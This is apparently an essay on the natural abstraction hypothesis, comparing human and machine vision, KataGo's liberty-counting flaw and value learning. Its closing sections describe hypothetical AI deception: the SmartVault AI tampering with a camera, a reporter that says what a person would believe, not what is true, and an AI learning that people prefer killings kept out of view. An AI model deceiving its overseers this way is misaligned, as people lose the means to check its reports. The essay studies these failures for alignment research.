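In a comment on the same post, John Maxwell separated two versions of the hypothesis. The "unique abstraction hypothesis" is that there is one natural way to divide up any given phenomenon, and that capable minds will converge on it. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" is only that the world has good summaries, perhaps several for the same phenomenon, and that minds use some of these. Maxwell accepts the second version but not the first, because different cultures, and even rival schools within one science, work with different concepts. He is still fairly optimistic, since a model that learned enough useful abstractions would probably have ours among them, though someone would then have to identify which ones they were.

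Wentworth's own position is somewhere in between. He expects minds to differ in which natural abstractions they use. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and an alien that cares about nothing on the Earth's surface may have no concept of a tree. But he expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete, so a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, and no mind has a slightly different natural concept instead. His evidence is that people can learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among countless similar meanings.

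Another reader objected that concepts should shift gradually with a mind's values, senses and training. Wentworth answered with a picture of points that form six clumps. Different clustering programs draw slightly different boundaries around the clumps. Some may merge them into three columns or two rows, but there is no continuous range of groupings between two and six.

The two versions have different implications for the cat in elephant skin. If the unique version is true, grouping animals by outline and grouping them by fur can't both be the natural way to do it. If only the useful version is true, both groupings could be useful, and people and ResNet-50 may have adopted different ones.

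### Two conditions for a natural latent

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a mind does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent could be calculated from another agent's latent alone.

Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on how to divide some of what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same probability to every combination of values. This agreement on observables need not cover everything they observe, and their latents can be completely different.

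The first condition on a latent L is mediation, which means that L accounts for all the dependence between the parts:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

Once we know L, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂ any better. If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, early rolls help predict later ones, but only because they reveal the bias. They wouldn't help someone who already knew it.

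The second condition is redundancy, which means that either part is enough to work out L:

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are any two functions. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches of the bicycle, a viewer can tell its colour from either one. The bias of the die does not meet this condition if each part is a single roll, because one roll reveals very little about the bias.

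A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either of two well-separated chunks of the gas gives the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk by measuring those in the other.

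### Why the translation always works

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that mediates between the same two parts. Alice's latent might be temperature, while Bob has never thought of temperature and instead keeps track of every molecule in the gas between the two chunks. If that accounts for everything the chunks have in common, it also determines the temperature.

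Wentworth and Lorell explain this as a flow of information. Anything that X₁ reveals about X₂ has to go through Bob's latent. Both parts reveal Alice's latent, so information about it must go through Bob's latent too.

The exact case also has a short proof. When Bob's latent is fixed at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. But by redundancy these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can be equal every time only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of Bob's latent.

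It follows that if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. They contain the same information, even if Alice writes the temperature in Celsius and Bob in Fahrenheit.

The conditions are also necessary. Both agents' latents mediate by assumption, so it remains to show that Alice's must also satisfy redundancy. Suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed, because once X₁ is known, there is no uncertainty about it left for X₂ to reduce. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and these two requirements together are redundancy. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* applies the same argument to more than two parts and derives a milder requirement, that we can still work out the latent after leaving out any one part.

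### Near misses

Many datasets have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each of the data's two parts determines the same quantity with certainty and the parts have nothing else in common, and real data rarely meet these conditions. The theorem is useful because it still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

The size of the error is easiest to state in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a compact proof of the approximate version, which for Alice's latent A and Bob's latent B amounts to

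H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂)

Here H is the uncertainty left about A once we know the quantity after the bar, and I is how much the two parts still depend on each other once we know Bob's latent. If all three terms on the right are small, Bob's latent very nearly determines Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches give the same answer. On average, the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so it must determine Carol's first answer to within 0.058 bits.

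Redundancy is still a demanding condition, because each part must nearly determine the latent by itself. A weaker, "stochastic" definition only requires that once we have seen one part, the other adds almost nothing to what we know about the latent. The translation guarantee is cleaner under the original definition, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, one of the original kind does too. Their first proof contained a fatal error. In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell proved the result in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, using the proof-checking language Lean.

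The error can grow by a constant factor under this result. The first version of the proof gave a factor of 1,771, and contributors have since cut it to 96. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits therefore guarantees a latent of the original kind with an error of at most 0.096 bits. The first version allowed an error of 1.77 bits, which would make the guarantee useless for a yes-or-no concept. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2.

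### Texture across patches, shape across views

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss shape and texture. What follows applies their definitions to pictures as an illustration, with invented numbers.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two small patches, far apart on the surface of one object. The texture is one of two equally likely kinds, cat fur or elephant skin, and so is the overall shape, cat or elephant. Before we look at anything, we have one bit of uncertainty about each. Suppose that a single patch always leaves us 95% sure of the texture but only 60% sure of the shape, perhaps because of a slight curve in the surface. The remaining uncertainty is

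−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is how sure we are. For texture this comes to 0.29 bits and for shape to 0.97 bits, so a patch settles most of the question about texture and almost none of the question about shape.

If Bob's latent accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, the bound on the translation error is twice these figures. The table also shows results for parts made of three patches each, assuming every patch contributes independent evidence.

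| Each part of the data | Uncertainty about texture | Bound for texture | Uncertainty about shape | Bound for shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0.29 bits | 0.57 bits | 0.97 bits | 1.94 bits |
| Three patches | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.92 bits | 1.83 bits |

Texture nearly meets the redundancy condition, and comes closer when the parts are larger. The bounds for shape exceed the one bit of uncertainty we started with, so they don't rule out that Bob could explain everything two patches have in common and still not know whether he was looking at a cat or an elephant.

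Texture doesn't fully explain the correlation between patches, though. Two patches of the same cat are also lit by the same lamp, so if one is bright, the other is more likely to be bright, even when we know both are fur. The natural latent across patches would have to include lighting and coat colour as well as texture.

We can also divide the data into two photographs of the whole animal, with X₁ taken from the front and X₂ taken later from the side, under another lamp. If either photograph leaves us 95% sure of the animal's solid shape, shape has the same 0.29 bits of remaining uncertainty that texture had across patches. Shape can therefore qualify too, but only together with texture, because both photographs also show the fur, and a latent without texture would not account for everything they have in common. The latent excludes lighting because it differs between the two photographs.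 Some views reveal less about shape than others, as when a mug is photographed with its handle hidden and could be a beaker.

Even for the patches, the answer for shape depends on whether we compare them two at a time or all at once. If we cut the picture of a cat into 16 patches and cover any one, the other 15 will usually still show a cat. Shape therefore passes the milder test for many parts, although it fails badly for pairs.

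What counts as natural therefore depends on how the data are divided. Both divisions are reasonable for a creature with eyes, because patches are separated in space and views are usually separated in time. The theorem takes the division as given, but Wentworth said in a talk at the Topos Institute that we can pick the chunks of the world so that their summaries have few dimensions, so the choice of chunks is part of the hypothesis.

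This may help explain why larger crops raised shape bias and why multi-view training helped models match solid shapes. A network that trains on small random crops receives something like the patches, and one that must relate several views of the same object receives something like the views. But nobody has shown that these networks represent natural latents.

Neither division gives the general concept of a cat, which has to cover animals that differ in shape, coat and pose. To get that concept, the parts would have to be different cats. In replies to readers, Wentworth says that the summary of a cluster is its statistics, and that the members are independent of one another once we know them. A single cat reveals little about these statistics, just as a single roll reveals little about a die, but two large groups of cats would give similar estimates.

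### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Bob may not have the concept in any useful sense. When he uses X₁ as his latent, he has only stored one of the observations, and Alice's concept is a function of it in the way that "cat" is a function of the pixels in a photograph. The function may also be very hard to compute. An encrypted message and its key determine the original text, but a reader who doesn't know the method of encryption could search for it for years. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes a related theory of when two agents will use the same latent variables, which compares whole systems of these variables.

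Agreement on observables is a strong assumption for people and vision models. Some models respond to patterns too faint for people to see, so these models and people can't assign the same probabilities to pictures in full detail. The theorem could still apply to coarser observations, such as blurred pictures, if both made the same predictions about them.

Even if the two agents agreed completely, the theorem would guarantee translation only for pictures that both expect to occur. Suppose cat outlines and cat fur always went together. Alice's latent could then be the outline and Bob's the fur, and each would be a function of the other. This translation would fail on a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Neither the theorem nor a classifier's training objective determines what to call such a picture, so cue-conflict images test the cases that the guarantee doesn't cover.

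Image classifiers pose a more basic problem, because they may have no model of the observables at all. Alice and Bob each have a probability for every combination of X₁ and X₂, but a network trained only to label pictures never has to learn which patches tend to occur together. Its representation therefore doesn't have to account for the dependence between two patches, or between two views. The label doesn't fully explain that dependence, since even when we know that a picture shows a cat, one patch of ginger fur is a good reason to expect another. The classifier can discard the coat's colour, the animal's solid shape and anything else that doesn't help with the label, and no theorem about mediating latents will recover them from what remains.

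A generative model is a better candidate for Bob because it has to learn which patches go together. CLIP falls between the two. It matches pictures to captions, so the picture is one part of the data and the caption is the other. The information they share is mostly what people choose to write about, so both are far more likely to reveal "cat" than the exact pattern of the fur.

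## Does divergent perception count against natural abstractions?

The differences between human and machine vision suggest a simple argument against the natural abstraction hypothesis:

1. If the hypothesis is true, capable minds that learn about the same world will come to use roughly the same concepts.
2. People and vision models learn about the same world.
3. Vision models are capable enough for the hypothesis to apply to them.
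4. People and vision models use different concepts.

If all four premises are true, the hypothesis is false. Its defenders mostly dispute the last three, and critics complain that they do so by weakening the first without acknowledging it.

### Are the concepts really different?

Texture bias is weaker evidence than it first seems that humans and machines have different concepts. Doshi and colleagues found that removing background texture from the cue-conflict images increased ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as retraining on style-transferred pictures usually does. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used a procedure closer to the tests psychologists give children. With clean backgrounds, most models preferred shape, though they varied much more than people do.

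Two systems can also rely on different cues and still share a concept. One person may recognise a neighbour by her walk and another by her voice, but they have the same neighbour in mind. AlexNet's layers contained plenty of information about shape, even though its answers depended little on it.

Other results are stronger evidence that many models perceive differently from people, for reasons other than texture. A standard network can represent a patch of noise almost exactly as it represents a cat, and Feather and colleagues found that other networks mostly fail to recognise the same noise. These networks therefore differ from one another as well as from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one vision transformer matched people's choices about broad categories only 36% of the time on ordinary photographs.

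### The valley of confused abstractions

Perhaps these models are too weak for the hypothesis to apply. This defence draws on a graph by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. The graph, which Hubinger (2019) explains in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, plots how easy a model is to understand against how strong it is. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. This dip is the "valley of confused abstractions". Near human level, the concepts become crisp and familiar. Beyond it, they stay crisp but become increasingly alien, by which Olah means very useful but harder and harder for people to learn.

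If current vision models are in the valley, better models will lose their texture bias. Defenders of natural abstractions explain adversarial examples in a similar way, but attribute them more to the data. Photographs of cats and dogs can be pictured as two clouds of points. Many boundaries separate the clouds, including some that pass very close to both, so a tiny change to a typical cat photograph can move it across the boundary. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the points, which tends to align it with differences that people can see.

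The graph has little evidence behind it. In a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah says he drew it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition based on informal observations. Among networks that read handwritten digits, he found one with no hidden layers easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer very hard. AlexNet was easier than the single-hidden-layer network, and InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) was easier still. He lists several other possible causes of this pattern, such as overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training data. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that language models follow the curve, because tiny transformers turned out to be fairly easy to understand. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan objects that classifiers may only appear to have human-like concepts, since researchers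 did not know how the networks construct them.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether stronger models are easier to understand. They showed people pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and pictures that hardly activated it, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. When the examples were natural photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Networks that made more human-like errors were no easier to understand.

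This is evidence against the idea that models become steadily clearer after the valley, but it isn't conclusive. GoogLeNet was the clearest model in Olah's comparison, so the later networks could be past the peak. That would put the peak well before human level on many visual tasks. A network may also spread a familiar concept over many units that make no sense individually.

Behavioural comparisons are mixed. Kubota and Fukiage's results on distance judgements show the predicted rise and fall in models' likeness to people. But in 2022, larger models matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than smaller ones did. ViT-22B's high shape bias looks like a recovery after the predicted fall, but a commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post about adversarial examples, suspects that scale may not be the cause. While making models bigger, researchers had also been changing training and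 architecture to correct texture bias.

The same post describes a clearer success. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained image classifiers, then looked for small image changes that would alter the classifiers' answers. These changes also altered people's answers, even though they were less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The networks had evidently learned something close to human category boundaries. But adversarial training imposes the human assumption that tiny changes never matter, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that robust and interpretable models will need such assumptions built into their training. The result therefore shows that networks can learn human-like boundaries, but it doesn't show that they would do so without such assumptions.

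### Does video bring models closer to people?

A different defence is that people and image classifiers don't learn about the same world in the relevant sense. Our ancestors saw moving scenes, where noticing the shape of an approaching tiger mattered more for survival than studying the texture of its fur. People also infer depth when they look at a flat picture. A classifier receives only separate still images. If this explains texture bias, models trained on video should use shape more.

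Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues tested something close to this prediction in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations* (2022). They trained a ResNet-50, which they call VITO, to give similar representations to frames from the same short video clip. They compared its errors with people's on edge drawings, cue-conflict images, and blurred or noisy pictures, all of which make texture a poor guide to what is shown.

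| Model | Training material | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| VITO | Video | 0.422 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Photographs | 0.389 |
| ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures | Photographs | 0.330 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Photographs | 0.329 |
| R3M | Video with language | 0.054 |

VITO's score supports the prediction, but its training differed in other ways besides the use of video. It used unusually large crops, covering at least 40% of a frame, and Hermann and colleagues found that larger crops raise shape bias by themselves. Parthasarathy and colleagues also selected VITO's training videos to match ImageNet's categories. Training on video isn't enough by itself. R3M, which was also trained on video, recognised only 13% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, probably because its videos of everyday activities had little to do with most of the categories.

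Multi-view training gives stronger support. VGGT matched people at telling solid objects apart, while DINOv2, which learned from single pictures, fell far short. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* also reports that, for a chosen point on one view of an object, VGGT's middle layers drew mainly on the same part of the object in the other view, even though that part had moved within the picture. This is more relevant to the hypothesis than a test score, because convergence is a claim about internal structure. However, the researchers picked the points by hand, and VGGT trained on measured depths and camera positions, which are more exact than anything our eyes provide.

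The prediction therefore seems right about solid shape but seems to underestimate what models can learn from still pictures. SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from stills and did well on visual anagrams, and blurring the test pictures was enough to make an old convolutional network rely mostly on shape. Photographs evidently contain enough information for a model to learn flat shapes, so the lack of movement can't explain why many models use those shapes so little.

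### A colour camera and a black-and-white one

All these defences explain divergence by some difference between the learners. Critics object that defenders can always find one. Suppose two systems explore the same world with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first system develops a concept of blue, a defender can say that the cameras differ, so the case doesn't count against natural abstractions. A defender can give the same kind of reply if the systems live in different places, have different amounts of memory or pursue different goals.

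The critics use a simple game to show how goals affect concepts. The board is a six-by-six grid of black and white squares whose colours a program can change. One program scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and another for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both programs have to be short, the first needs a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the rim. A program of unlimited length needs neither, because it can have a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. Once defenders require similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that similar minds form similar concepts.

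One reply is that the natural abstraction hypothesis does not require every mind to have every natural concept. Wentworth expects minds to use different selections from a shared stock, so a system without "blue" no more counts against the hypothesis than a tropical islander without "snow". However, a system whose concept was slightly different from blue and worked just as well would count against it.

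Defenders also expect the selections to overlap more as minds become more general. If the two programs play on the same board, each has to predict the other's moves, so both need all the concepts. Differences in senses also matter less for general minds. People who are blind and deaf can learn to speak by touching a speaker's face, and physicists study light that no one can see. A system with a black-and-white camera could learn about blue if it could also read or use a prism.

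These replies are reasonable, but they also apply to evidence in favor of the hypothesis. An image classifier has one sense and one narrow goal, so if only general minds have to converge, most of the vision models in these comparisons can't refute the hypothesis, and the cases where they match human vision can't do much to support it either.

Wentworth also argues that enough data should outweigh differences in starting assumptions, across an extremely wide range of them. Two people with different guesses about a coin's bias will end up with nearly the same estimate after thousands of tosses. But the data must bear on the question, and more examples of ordinary cats won't settle what to call a cat shape with the skin texture of an elephant.

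Even plentiful, relevant data may not be enough, given how networks learn. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million examples, the network made no errors on ten million test points. In most directions, though, its boundary lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so there were errors that random testing had missed. A person would need far fewer examples to notice that there are only two radii.

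### A Go program with almost the right concept

In Go, differences between humans and programs are harder to blame on the senses or the surroundings, because a program receives the exact position of every stone. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left is captured.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games, even though the opponent was not a good player. In its best-known strategy, the opponent builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround that group, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned the strategy and can beat KataGo with it unaided.

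One conjecture is that KataGo has learned a slightly wrong way of counting liberties. The correct method is to list the empty points next to the group and count each one once. An easier method is for every stone to add its own liberties to a total passed along from its neighbours. The two methods usually give similar results, but on a ring of stones the total can travel all the way round, so that the same liberties are added again. A ring that is about to die then seems to have plenty of liberties. Avoiding this mistake requires tracking which stones have already been counted, but large rings are rare in normal play, so training provides little pressure to do so. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author notes that the program can solve similar problems without a large ring but consistently fails when there is one.

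If the conjecture is right, KataGo's concept is very close to the human one but not the same. We should not find this if Wentworth is right that concepts are discrete. A defender can answer that the training games contained too few rings. KataGo's developers tested this, in effect, when they added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent using rings still won 65% of its games against the retrained program. After a further round of training, another opponent won 56%, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move. The extra data made the attack less successful, as Wentworth's argument implies, but did not remove the flaw.

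Weak play does not convincingly explain the flaw either, since *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that a program can surpass top professionals and still be vulnerable. The flaw is also not limited to one architecture, since *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same attack worked on a program built on a vision transformer. Perhaps these networks don't have enough memory or layers to count correctly around a large ring. That would be the kind of physical limit that defenders of natural abstractions accept as an exception, but it would also mean that very strong play does not require the natural concept.

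### Agreement from shared data

Defenders of natural abstractions can explain away divergence, but their critics can do the same with agreement just as easily. A recent objection is that models converge because they all learn from material made by people. We build cameras for the wavelengths we can see, point them at things that interest us and describe the results in our own words. A vision model and a language model may both have a concept of a car only because people photograph cars and write about them. Pooling more datasets would not rule this out, since people chose what to record in all of them. A model trained only on simulated particles or maps of galaxies might learn concepts with no human counterpart.

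Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that similarity between two models does not establish what either one represents. They use a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state becomes active when a person sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in poor light. We could say it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. The correlations are the same under both descriptions, so Landau and Keren look to the state's function in the rest of the system. Metamers raise the same puzzle. If a network's "cat" representation responds to cats and to certain patches of noise, responding to the noise is a mistake only if the network's function is to find cats.

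The shared-data objection is plausible for models trained on captions, but shared data cannot fully explain the agreement. Pandey and colleagues' transformers came to group objects by shape after learning from uncaptioned images of a simulated chamber, which no photographer had framed. This is a small example with only a few artificial objects. The older networks are a harder case for the objection, because they learned from human photographs with human labels and still differed from people in the ways that prompted this debate.

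### Can the hypothesis lose?

If defenders can blame every difference on data or weakness, and critics can credit every agreement to human-made data, no experiment will settle the matter. An explanation of a failure is informative only if it predicts what correcting the supposed cause will do. Several of the defenders' explanations make such predictions, and researchers have tested them.

| Supposed cause of divergence | Change | Result |
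|---|---|---|
| Still pictures | Train on several views | VGGT matched people on solid shape |
| Convolution | Use attention instead | Shape bias hardly changed |
| Too few pictures | Train on billions | Models joined up outlines almost as well as people, but still differed in similarity judgements |
| Weak models | Use stronger ones | Single units became no easier to understand |
| Missing rare cases | Add them to training | KataGo's flaw shrank but remained |

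The record is mixed, which at least shows that the explanations can fail. In 2018, two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, discussed a similar test. Yudkowsky predicted that more computing power would not remove the strange errors that adversarial examples expose. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work if the network had enough capacity and data. If very large networks with ample adversarial training still had decision boundaries that made no sense to people, it would be much harder to blame the mismatch on weak models.

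Different evidence would refute different versions of the natural abstractions hypothesis. On the unique version, there is only one natural way to divide up a phenomenon. This version would be false if two capable minds predicted the same phenomenon equally well with different concepts, and kept those concepts however much they learned. KataGo is close to a counterexample but falls short, because its way of counting liberties loses games that the correct way would win.

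Wentworth's claim that natural concepts are discrete also implies that there is no smooth range of equally good alternatives. Researchers could test this by training a long series of networks with slightly different data or goals and comparing the concepts they form. Tight clusters would support the claim, and a gradual drift would count against it. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* found something like a drift, since shape bias rose steadily as training shifted from classification to generation. But shape bias measures how much weight a network gives to each cue. All the networks could have had the same concepts of outline and fur and weighted them differently, so a proper test would need to compare their representations.

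Under the useful version, minds can use any of several good summaries, so two minds may divide up animals differently without refuting it. But it rules out a mind that predicts as wide a range of things as people do but has no concepts from which ours can easily be recovered. "Easily" needs a limit set in advance, because a large enough program can work out "cat" from the raw pixels, whatever concepts the model has. A fair test might allow a simple classifier and a few hundred labelled examples. If a model could predict what animals will do next in a video as well as people can, but no such classifier could find the cats in its representations, that would be strong evidence against the useful version. The failures in older vision models are much milder, since simple classifiers could usually recover the shape even from AlexNet.

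## What does the divergence mean for teaching an AI human concepts?

Even a model that can represent the human concept of a cat may learn to use the word "cat" for something else, because the same labelled examples can fit several concepts. How much harm this does depends on how often the human concept and the learned one lead to different labels once the model is in use.

### Right in training, wrong in use

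Suppose people decide what counts as a cat by its shape, and a company wants its model to do the same. In the training pictures, a rule based on shape and a rule based on texture give the same answer 99% of the time. In use, the model is also given pictures of soft toys, statues, fur coats and shaved pets, and the two rules agree only 70% of the time. A model that learned the texture rule would be 99% accurate in training but only 70% accurate in use.

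The numbers are invented, but they show why ordinary testing gives so little warning. If the company checks the model on 20 more pictures from the same source, the chance that the rules agree on all of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About ten in every 1,000 training pictures support the shape rule, but a large model can memorise those exceptions and still use the texture rule on the rest. And if labellers get 1% of the pictures wrong, there will be about as many wrong labels as pictures that distinguish the two rules.

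Anyone who looked at the picture in this example would know the right answer. Teaching a concept is harder when people can't tell which answer is right.

### What is true and what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses such a case using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Those actions might stop a thief, or they might make the camera show a diamond after the real one has gone.

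To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a truthful answer "eliciting latent knowledge", where latent knowledge is knowledge that the model uses but does not report. The obvious approach is to add a component, the reporter, that answers questions using the AI's internal computations, and to train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

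The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A "direct translator" takes the AI's own account of what is happening, converts it into human concepts and answers from that. A "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and gives that person's answer. In symbols,

translator's answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

simulator's answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

where q is the question and ω is the video together with the actions that led to it. P(s | ω) is what a person would believe about the state of the world, s, in human concepts. P′(s′ | ω) is what the AI's world-model implies about the state s′, in its own concepts, and c is a dictionary that converts the AI's description into the human one. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, for example, c might find the points occupied by the diamond and check whether they are inside the vault.

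When the camera shows what is there, the translator and the simulator give the same answer, so they have the same training loss. If the system tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The simulator's formula does not contain c, so a reporter can learn it without learning how the AI's concepts relate to ours. Training may even favour the simulator, because if people mislabel a few of the easy cases, it will reproduce their mistakes and get a lower loss. This would be the reverse of the cat example, where the rare disagreements favoured the right rule.

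Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data that would separate the two, and for a counterexample to each proposal. In one proposal, a trusted person secretly tampers with the camera and then supplies the true labels. An ordinary viewer would miss the trick, and so would a simulator of that viewer. The counterexample is a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts. It could detect any trick that a person had thought of and still miss tricks that depend on physics nobody understands.

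Another proposal is to use AI assistants to extend human understanding until it matches the AI's. This could fail if training a network that predicts well takes far fewer resources than training one that can also explain its predictions. A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the world-model that would let people predict best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

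This last case is a severe ontology mismatch. In a mismatch, people could think in terms of solid objects while the AI's model has only atoms, or the AI could predict society from principles that don't involve individuals' beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which a person would hardly recognise the AI's internal computations as concepts.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a plausible model on which it would fail, so the counterexamples don't show how likely failure is. They also considered training that favours simple or fast reporters. Favouring simple reporters could still select the simulator, because the simulator has to contain the whole human world-model, which has a fixed size, while the dictionary c may grow with the AI's world-model and eventually become more complicated than the simulator.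 Favouring fast reporters looked more hopeful, because a translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached.

Any translation will lose some information, but the loss is not always harmful. An AI might keep track of bacteria on behalf of someone who has no concept of them. A translation into that person's concepts would leave out the bacteria but could still include the coming fever, which is what the person cares about.

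### Wanting the cat to be well

A cat owner away from home wants her cat to be well, not just to look well on camera. Wentworth generalises this in *The Pointers Problem*. Human values concern things in people's world-models, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others, which people infer from what they see and hear. They also concern how these things actually are, including many that nobody will ever check.

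An AI that learns values from people's reactions to evidence can miss this difference. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A mass killing lowers a world's rank only if the pictures reveal it, so the AI learns that people prefer such killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences. They may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a medieval farmer would have with genetic engineering. Watching what people do isn't enough either, since someone may care about the happiness of strangers her choices will never affect.

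The "pointers" in the title are the links between concepts and the things they refer to. Some concepts, such as "ghost", probably refer to nothing. An AI that adopted the human world-model would inherit its errors and predict badly, but some things people value might not be defined in a more accurate model.

Natural latents are a partial answer because they guarantee a translation for concepts that meet their conditions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that an AI must also build its own goals on the translated concept, not merely keep track of "quoted human concepts". Otherwise, the AI could know exactly what the owner means by "well" and still pursue something else.

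### Mistaking ignorance for preference

An AI can also misjudge someone's values because it misjudges how she understands her situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who likes a bakery's coffee much better than a fast-food chain's. The bakery is in a courtyard she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it's unlocked, so she goes to the chain. An observer who assumes she knows all the routes will conclude that she prefers the chain.

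The researchers formalise this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone values from what she does. The standard version calculates

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

where ζ is the path that Alice took, R says how much she values each destination, and ∝ means "is proportional to". It assumes that she plans with a correct model, T, of where each action leads. The joint version also infers the simplified model, T̃, that she may have used instead:

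P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Under the standard version, Alice's path is very improbable unless she prefers the chain. Under the joint version, a preference for the bakery explains the path equally well if she thinks every building is locked. One path isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If she walks to the bakery on another day, when she can get there by the street, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

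Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse an AI may perform if it ignores T̃:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃)

where R_max is the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The part before the difference is 90 times the largest reward when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding could therefore be very costly in a task with distant rewards, though the formula gives a ceiling and not an estimate.

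To see whether such errors occur in practice, the researchers simulated people walking through three small grids towards a pink or a yellow goal. Blocks of dark squares obstructed the routes, but some blocks had light squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. A walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches could reach the pink goal in only one grid, and went to the yellow one instead in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

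The researchers then showed the paths to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% of them correctly inferred a preference for pink, and in three easier cases 98–99% were right. People's inferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint method and at 0.757 with those of the standard one. Each correlation is based on only four cases, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The difficult case is more informative, because most people got it right and the standard method got it completely wrong.

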